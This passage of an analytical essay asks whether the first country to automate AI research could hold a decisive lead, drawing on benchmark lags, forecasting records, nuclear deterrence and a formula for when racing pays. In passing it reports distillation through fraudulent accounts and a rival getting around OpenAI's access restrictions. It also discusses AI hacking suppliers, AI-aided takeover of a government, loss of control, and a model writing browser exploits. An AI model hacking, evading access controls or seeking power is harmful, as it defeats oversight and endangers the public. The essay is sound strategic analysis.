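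Companies overtake one another much faster than this. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Some of these changes may not mean much, because a higher score counts even if the difference is within the margin of error. The six longest leads all belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic. The rapid turnover is good evidence that no company has been able to hold a lead for long, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the United States could.

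### What the measurements leave out

These figures may understate how far behind followers are. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. A laboratory that had automated its own research might well keep the resulting system to itself, so outsiders are least able to measure the lead that matters most for the claim.

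Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poorly hosted model may do worse than it should.

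A short lag can also hide a wide capability gap. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

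### How followers catch up

A follower can read what the leader publishes or hire the people who wrote it. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs also know which experiments failed, and papers rarely include that.

Sometimes knowing that a method works is enough to help a rival catch up, because the rival can stop spending money on the alternatives. OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it trained its o1 reasoning model, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after the September 2024 preview of o1. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 didn't fully catch up, however, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

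Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can distil those models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which could make each one look like an ordinary busy customer. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in blaming their competitors' success on cheating, and the number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them.

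A follower can only distil a model it can access, so the leader could prevent this by no longer selling access to its best systems. The follower may also miss abilities that the leader's safeguards hide from customers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking.

Theft could remove the lag overnight, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. But the thief gets only the model as it was when stolen. If the leader keeps improving quickly, the thief has to steal again or use the stolen model for its own research to keep up.

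The second option requires compute, which is much harder to steal. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a follower stole an automated researcher but had only a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly the ratio between China and the United States, it could run only a seventh as many copies. In the equation from the previous section, the pace of progress depends on research labour raised to the power λ. The follower would progress at a seventh of the leader's pace if λ is 1, and at about 38% of it if λ is 0.5. Even after a perfect theft, the follower would fall behind again unless it kept copying the leader's advances.

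### Why some leads last for decades

Stealth aircraft show how little knowing the theory can help. American engineers designed the first ones using equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in the 1960s. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, only in 2017. The practical know-how that Arbel and Tokson emphasise was much harder to get than the equations. Similarly, a rival could take apart one of the machines that print the most advanced chips and still be unable to make its mirrors and light source, which come from specialised suppliers with long experience.

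AI software has so far been much easier to copy than either, as the measured lags show. But a leader in AI could come to depend on things that are hard to copy, such as enormous data centres, its own chip designs or factories full of robots. Its lead would then last longer than a lead in software alone.

### Do leaks speed up when research does?

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gave a reason to expect followers to fall behind. He imagined many projects competing while AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. Since industrialisation, he argued, a country with a 30-year lead could often have defeated the whole world. For example, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 together. If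 progress runs 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough.

Kokotajlo then argued that secrets would leak no faster than before, because they get out through people, who would still gossip, change jobs and spy at the same speed. If research becomes 10 times as fast and leaks don't, a project can make far more progress before its rivals hear about it. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would be easier to seal than a national economy. He put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, even with many competitors.

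Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this reasoning. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and everyone discovers 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. Once everyone discovers 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only five or six weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secrets.

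Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most progress comes from public ideas, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought a lead of a few months to three years could be decisive if a project kept it. He also thought a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start might be far enough ahead.

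The correction matters less if the leader makes most of its progress alone. A company with millions of automated researchers and more compute than anyone else might depend little on public ideas. The follower could then stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grew, as in the earlier example.

Kokotajlo returned to the question of leaks in an online exchange with Tom Davidson, who expects technology to spread to other countries unless the leader works hard to prevent it. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's research ran 100 times as fast as today's, foreign engineers would still need months to take its products apart and copy them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He added that leaks might become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets and a human spy couldn't get a job among the AIs.

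Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so he saw no reason to expect AI to speed up invention more than copying. He also thought companies give away more by selling and publishing than they lose to spies.

Much of the disagreement depends on how good the follower's AI is. Suppose that engineers today need a year to copy a new product, and that the leader's research runs at 100 times its present speed:

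| Follower's copying speed | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in the meantime, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 12 months | 100 years |
| 10 times as fast | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 times as fast | 4 days | 1 year |

Davidson's argument works in the last row, where the follower is no worse off than now. Kokotajlo thought the first two rows were more realistic, because a follower six months behind in a very fast explosion would have much weaker AI. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, leaving followers with AI about as good as the leader's. They would still have time to catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the leader to use its first months ahead to build an industrial lead and hold its rivals back.

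Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether other companies could bargain with the leader. Davidson thought that ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the runner-up to make a better one. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI might hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep important information offline or in employees' heads.

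Kokotajlo has the stronger argument if progress is 100 times as fast as today, but limits on compute and training time could make it much slower. For the 20 or 30 years of progress in the Gulf War example to happen in six months, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, and the leader would have to build the weapons as well as design them.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

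Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson's essay on economic growth that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. In earlier centuries a state with a small economy had little hope of resisting one with a large economy, but a state that can strike back after a nuclear attack doesn't need to be rich. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring a technological lead that could eventually take away the rival's ability to retaliate, though he called this more speculative.

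To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon the rival could fire back, at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each. Missile defences could stop some of the missiles fired from the surviving launchers, but one warhead that gets through can destroy the centre of a city.

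In reality the chances wouldn't be independent. If the attacker made a single mistake about how a rival hides its submarines, all of them might survive, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole attack to discover the mistake.

Missile submarines are probably the hardest target. They hide in a very large space, and sound, the main way of finding them, travels through water in complicated ways. AI could pick out faint signals that people miss, but only where sensors have recorded them, so a country would have to build sensors and spread them across the oceans. It would then have to follow every submarine continuously. A country that keeps only one or two submarines at sea is much more vulnerable than one that keeps many, so the same technology might threaten one rival and not another.

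Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see, because satellites can photograph them and AI can search the pictures quickly. But a launcher can move before a weapon arrives or hide in a tunnel, and its owner can park cheap decoys around it. AI would also help the owner, for instance by predicting when satellites will pass overhead.

An attacker could also try to block the order to fire. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass on launch orders after its leaders had died. An attack on the command network might therefore cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

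A cyberattack has similar problems. Many nuclear systems aren't connected to outside networks, as Arbel and Tokson note, and an attacker can't easily check that code hidden inside one will work when needed. A follower with weaker AI can also still do a lot of damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the frontier, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

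A disarming strike during a lead of a few months therefore looks very unlikely, unless superintelligence finds a weapon that nobody has thought of. Some people think it might, and *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by thezvi, summarises the candidates as advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyber weapons and things people haven't imagined yet. It would be unwise to rule out the last of these, since few people in 1930 expected the atomic bomb. But the leader would still have to produce enough of the weapon before its rivals learned what it was doing. Once they knew, they could send more submarines to sea or prepare to launch sooner, and neither would require AI as good as the leader's.

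A lead could bring a lot of power without disarming anyone. The leader might win a conventional war over a limited aim, read its rivals' secret messages or make other countries depend on its AI. A lead might also change who holds power at home. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through AI-aided lobbying and activism, and perhaps some trickery, rather than by fighting it.

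### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a decisive technological lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. For those four years the United States had the most powerful weapon in the world and a rival it distrusted.

The monopoly gave the United States some advantages. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, although historians still argue over whether the Soviet attack on Japanese forces mattered as much. Afterwards, the United States could bring most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Japan, although these particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic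 bombs. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason why the Soviet Union didn't shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and why it lifted the blockade the following year.

But the monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The blockade directly challenged the only nuclear power. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. One of its objections was that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. Any leader in AI would have the same problem today if it offered a rival a similar bargain.

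The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had the parts for only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. Each took a team of specialists around two days to assemble, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a secret American study concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

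Some prominent people suggested attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had an atomic bomb. President Truman's government held back partly for moral and political reasons, and partly because it had too few bombs to be certain of a quick victory.

Spies helped end the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It also had excellent physicists of its own, and everyone had known since Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Much of the remaining time went into finding uranium and building reactors and factories. Kokotajlo uses this case to show that a lead can last for years even when the follower has spies inside the project.

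American intelligence overestimated the country's lead in nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought a Soviet bomb most likely in the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August, and the United States learned of the test only when an aircraft collected radioactive dust a few days later. A government that relies on having three more years may therefore have none. A rival's progress in AI may also be harder to detect than a nuclear test, because it releases no radioactive dust.

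A leader in AI could copy its software millions of times, so it would not face a limit like the shortage of atomic bombs that held back the United States in 1946. But Russia and China can strike American cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do then. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but President Kennedy was unwilling to risk the few Soviet weapons that might get through. To turn its lead into power, a leader in AI would need a much greater superiority than the United States had in 1946 or 1962.

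### How to tell that a lead is becoming durable

A lasting lead would probably be visible in several measurements before it had any decisive effect. One high score isn't enough to show such a lead, because leaders have often lost the top score within weeks.

| What to measure | Recent value | Sign of a durable lead |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag on private tests | Perhaps 4 to 8 months | It grows over several generations of models |
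| Time a country's best model stays clearly ahead of every foreign one | 6 or 7 months for the United States | More than a year, as for GPT-4 and open models |
| Time from a public demonstration to a working copy | 4 months for o1 and R1 | Followers know that a method works but can't reproduce it |
| Difference between a laboratory's internal and released models | Unknown to outsiders | Auditors find that it is growing |
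| Leader's share of the compute used for AI | About seven times China's for the United States | It keeps growing even as followers build more chips |

If AI progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow even while the lag in the first row stays the same.

The best test of Kokotajlo's argument would be for a leading company to stop publishing and keep its best models to itself. If its rivals kept improving at nearly the same pace, that would mean they had been finding most of the ideas themselves or getting them in other ways. If the rivals slowed sharply, the leader could widen its lead by secrecy alone, though it would lose the revenue from selling those models.

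Military power would leave different signs. A country that meant to disarm a nuclear rival would have to build large numbers of sensors and interceptors, which satellites and foreign intelligence services could partly observe. If a rival such as China or Russia began to keep many more submarines at sea, or gave commanders more freedom to launch without new orders, that could also be a sign that it no longer trusted its weapons to survive an attack. It might be wrong, but it knows more about its own weak points than outsiders do.

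## How to weigh the claim under uncertainty

Governments have to decide how hard to push AI research before anyone knows whether a lead would last. They can still multiply probabilities along the five links, discount claims from people with a stake in the answer, check how earlier forecasts turned out, and compare the gains and losses from different actions. The probabilities and values below are invented for illustration unless a named source gives them.

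### Multiplying along the five links

The claim is true only if AI takes over AI research, the speed-up compounds, the leader keeps its lead, the lead turns into power, and the leader keeps control of what it built. If each step has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. So a person can think each step is likely and still think the whole claim is probably false.

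Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this method to a related question, whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. The product is about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

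The main objection is that this method can easily give too low an answer. Before the 2016 American election, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which made his chance of the nomination less than 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong by itself, but NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* analyses a mistake in the reasoning. As Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains, Silver had treated the hurdles as independent, although success at one can improve a candidate's chances at the next. If Trump's chances had risen from 50% at the first hurdle to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the others, his chance of the nomination would have been 14%.

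Treating related events as independent helped send an innocent woman to prison. At Sally Clark's 1999 trial for the murder of her two babies, a paediatrician squared the chance of one unexplained infant death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and told the court that the chance of two was about 1 in 73 million. But two deaths in one family may have a common cause, which would make the second much more likely once the first had happened. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts that Clark spent three years in prison before the courts overturned her conviction.

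Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one takes the earlier links as given. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which those links have held, so they judge the next one by the world they know. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate and speed up. If it is, each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Each link then has a 60% chance on average, but the chance that all five hold is about 30%, nearly four times the 8% you get by multiplying the five averages.

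The fifth link is probably an exception to this pattern. Very fast progress would help a leader stay ahead of its imitators, but would give it less time to check that it still controlled its systems. Suppose the leader's chance of keeping control is 40% if research speeds up easily and 80% if it doesn't. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all five links hold falls from 30% to 13%. So this claim needs a smaller correction for correlated steps than an argument whose steps all become more likely together.

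The number of steps in an argument also affects the final probability. Many people hesitate to call any uncertain prediction more than 90% likely, so splitting a claim into ten steps will probably give an answer below 35%. Carlsmith recognised this problem but replied that a short argument can hide steps, and that some conclusions require many things to be true. He got about 5% again when he reworked his argument with three premises instead of six, but this is weak confirmation because he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

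A conclusion can still be true if one link in the argument for it fails. In Sytsma's model, a country can gain a decisive economic advantage without an intelligence explosion, so a lasting lead could follow even if the second link failed. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding routes can make a conclusion look too likely. If someone lists five independent routes to dominance and gives each a modest 10%, the chance that at least one works is 41%, and a longer list would raise it further. Most routes to dominance through AI depend on the same few assumptions, such as that the leader can stop others from copying it, so they would tend to fail together.

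The chain is perhaps most useful for finding out where two people disagree. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) lists six conditions for a superintelligent system to gain catastrophic power within a couple of weeks, and argues that disputes about such a rapid takeoff come down to which condition is implausible. He doubts that the system could learn enough about the physical world in time, because an experiment takes as long for a brilliant researcher as for a mediocre one. In his simulation, even a perfect searcher needed about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one, but this mostly follows from his assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The time experiments take still bears on whether a lead could become military power, although a leader who is a year ahead would have much more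 than two weeks.

### Discounting interested testimony

The paediatrician's figure would have been misleading even if his arithmetic had been right, because it is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two babies. Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. The same test applies to what people say. In a blog post about AI forecasting, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". A listener can weigh such a claim by asking how likely the speaker was to make it if it were false.

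Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the first country to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead. An AI company that is raising money then claims that this will happen. The listener thinks the company would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 80% likely if it were false. In 100 such situations, the claim would be true in 20, and the company would make it in 18 of them. It would be false in 80, and the company would make it in 64 of them. The claim is therefore true in 18 of the 82 situations where the company makes it, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

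The table applies the same calculation to other statements, always starting from 20%.

| Statement | Probability of hearing it if the claim is true | Probability of hearing it if the claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that is raising money says a lead will last | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| A company calls for a slowdown that would cost it a great deal | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |
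| A company calls for a slowdown that would also help it | 0.3 | 0.2 | 27% |
| A lifelong critic of the industry dismisses the claim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |

The two calls for a slowdown may be worded identically. The 0.05 fits a company that would give up a lot by slowing down, and the 0.2 one with other reasons to ask for a slowdown.

Even the 60% is probably too high for this claim. A company's staff can see how much of their research AI does, so a call to slow down that goes against the company's own interest is good evidence for the first two links. They know much less about whether China could catch up or whether superior AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. The listener should therefore raise the probabilities of the first two links and leave the others roughly where they were.

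The same reasoning applies to critics as to companies. Someone who has dismissed every AI forecast for twenty years would almost certainly dismiss this one whether or not it was true, so the dismissal lowers a listener's belief by only two points. The listener would learn much more if such a critic changed sides, or if a company chief who had always expected a lasting lead began to doubt it.

Repetition can make weak testimony look strong. If ten companies independently made the statement in the first row of the table, the listener's belief would rise from 20% to 45%. But heads of AI companies read one another's essays, share investors and hire one another's staff, so ten statements may be little more evidence than one. People without a financial stake can have a similar problem. Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are "heavily selected" for being worried about AI, as he is,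 and that this probably distorts his judgment in ways that are hard to correct.

The objection to this method is that the listener has to guess the probabilities. Anyone who dislikes a company can assume it would say anything, and so dismiss everything it says. A forecast that others can check partly solves this, because the company will look foolish if the forecast is wrong. For example, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this only about a 6% chance but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The post also said that a more precise prediction with some earlier milestones would have been better, because outsiders could have judged sooner whether Anthropic was on course.

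### Checking track records

For decades, researchers promised human-level AI much too early. More recent forecasters have been wrong in both directions. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

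| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software faults repaired | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks completed | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
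| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were closer on test scores than on AI's effects in the world. They greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but thinks this explains only part of the error. The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results couldn't show which group understood the long run better.

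Expertise doesn't settle whom to believe either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

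*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the most detailed forecast to test. It describes month by month how an American company automates its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timing was close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely when they began writing.

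In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions had come true on time. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the group had overestimated the starting level. In a later update, the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of what it had predicted.

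The group chose both the predictions and the method of grading them. If it had averaged all the individual predictions instead of the averages for each category, its score would have been 75% instead of about 65%. But it also published its misses, some of which bear on whether a lead can last. In the scenario, the leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead was between zero and two months. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and giving them priority for computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was close to right.

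*Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions to be on track and one clearly wrong, with two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade. Since open models are one of the main ways for followers to catch up, this miss weakens his argument about geopolitics more than his argument about how capable AI will become. The two records suggest that people who expect an intelligence explosion have been better at predicting AI's abilities than at predicting how rivals would behave. But these are only two records, from forecasters who share many assumptions.

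### Why good forecasters still disagree

FRI also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. In June 2026 the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Kokotajlo expects an "automated coder" much sooner than that. His median date for one moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in its next update.

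Part of this gap arises because the two groups are predicting different things. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Such a system could exist for years before AI could do every other kind of office work. The AI Futures Project also assumes that developers go as fast as they technically can, so its forecasts would not be wrong if a government slowed developers down.

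The rest of the gap depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well. In a simple version of his calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, and he thinks an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He expects the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the present speed-up is instead 1.2 times, near the top of what METR measured, the same calculation gives about 33 months. If it is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the gain doubles every three and a half months, the calculation gives about nine months.

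The AI Futures Project also made forecasts from companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and got similar dates. It finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing them, with one exception, and admit that they may have been biased without knowing it. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, estimated a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. His model gave 70%, and he lowered it partly because of problems the model might have missed.

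The panel's answers have weaknesses too. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), one question asked people to choose between three scenarios for 2030, and even the slowest described something close to AGI. People who expected less than that had no accurate option. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests the opposite error, because recent test results implied that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

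Both groups revised their views towards faster progress or larger effects in 2026, which is some reason to take early dates more seriously than a year ago. Averaging the two groups' dates would be a mistake, because the midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which neither group's reasoning supports. A government that takes both groups seriously should prepare both for AI research to change completely within a few years and for it not to.

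The main objection to relying on track records is that nobody has one for most of this claim. Forecasters have shown they can predict test scores a year ahead. Aschenbrenner and others have predicted that automated research would give one country a decisive lead, but nobody can check that yet because no country has fully automated its AI research. A good record on the first link is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the third or fourth.

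### When racing would pay

Rivals may race even when they have nothing to gain from it, though people often treat their racing as proof that it makes sense. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence of which.

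A rough formula can show what racing depends on. To a first approximation, it pays only if

p × Δ × (W − L) > δ × (S − C)

where:

- p is the probability that whoever automates AI research first would gain a lasting lead;
- Δ is how much racing raises a country's chance of being first, assuming that its rival will be first otherwise;
- W is how good the future would be if the country gained the lead, and L how good it would be if its rival did;
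- δ is how much racing adds to the probability of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or losing control of AI;
- S is how good the future would be without a catastrophe, and C how good it would be with one.

The left side is a country's expected gain from racing, and the right side is its expected loss. Suppose p and Δ are both 0.3, W is 100, L is 40, S is 70 and C is 0. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.3 × 60, or 5.4. Each percentage point of added risk adds 0.7 to the expected loss, so racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 7.7 percentage points. If p is only 0.05, the limit falls to about 1.3 points.

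The first four links of the chain belong in p. The fifth, keeping control, belongs only in δ, because including it in both would count the same danger twice. If we use Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% as the risk of catastrophe without a race, and a race doubled that risk, δ would be 5 percentage points. Racing would then be worthwhile for someone who put p at 0.3 but not for someone who put it at 0.05.

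The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Most added risk at which racing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 points |
| A lasting lead is unlikely (p = 0.05) | 1.3 points |
| The rival speeds up in response, so racing helps less (Δ = 0.1) | 2.6 points |
| The rival's victory would not be so bad (L = 80) | 2.6 points |
| The rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (L = 0) | 12.9 points |

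A change in L would probably change S as well, which the table does not account for. The formula also leaves out the ordinary benefits of faster AI, such as earlier medicines, and the financial cost of a race. More importantly, it compares racing only with not racing, although a government has many other options.

Δ deserves more attention than it usually gets. Supporters of racing often focus mostly on how much is at stake, W − L. Amadori and colleagues observe that those who hope democracies will lead rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, and that they treat China as a serious contender. If the rival can match every increase in speed, Δ is close to zero and the size of W − L hardly matters.

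### Who chooses the values

The strongest objection to the calculation is that its result depends on whose values go into it. An American official may put L at 40 or lower, and a Chinese official would probably swap W and L. Someone in Brazil might see little difference between the two outcomes. If W − L is only 5, racing is no longer worthwhile once it adds more than about 0.6 points of risk, yet a catastrophe would be as likely to kill Brazilians as Americans. The people who decide whether to race therefore get most of the benefit of winning but share the risk with everyone else.

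The problem also exists within countries. The head of a laboratory might gain enormous power or wealth from winning, while the average citizen might gain a little, but both would have their lives to lose. A government that relies on a laboratory's estimate of δ is relying on a source with a strong interest in a low estimate.

Very large stakes strengthen the case for racing only if they increase W − L, the difference between the two victors, proportionally more than S − C, the loss from catastrophe. Some people argue that even a small chance of a lasting lead justifies racing, because the winner could shape the next million years and a tiny p multiplied by an immense W would still be large. But a catastrophe would destroy the same million years, so S − C would be immense too. If every value in the example is multiplied by a billion, the most added risk at which racing is worthwhile is still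 7.7 points, because the ratio of W − L to S − C stays the same.

Many people distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability of an enormous prize determines the result, because anyone could then win an argument by describing a bigger prize. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would prevent this, but it could also hide serious danger. A government that ignored every risk below 0.1% could take a hundred separate risks of 0.05% each and end up with almost a 5% chance of disaster without ever having considered it. Estimates this small are rarely reliable, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is usually much larger than the estimate itself.

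### Choices that do fairly well on every view

A government that cannot settle on p or δ can look for actions that would turn out tolerably well whichever view is right. The clearest example is better measurement, such as regular reports from companies on how they use AI in research. These would give the government some warning of an intelligence explosion. If none were coming, the reports could help it avoid paying for a race that would gain it nothing. Public reports might alarm a rival or show it where to catch up, but companies could give the most sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence.

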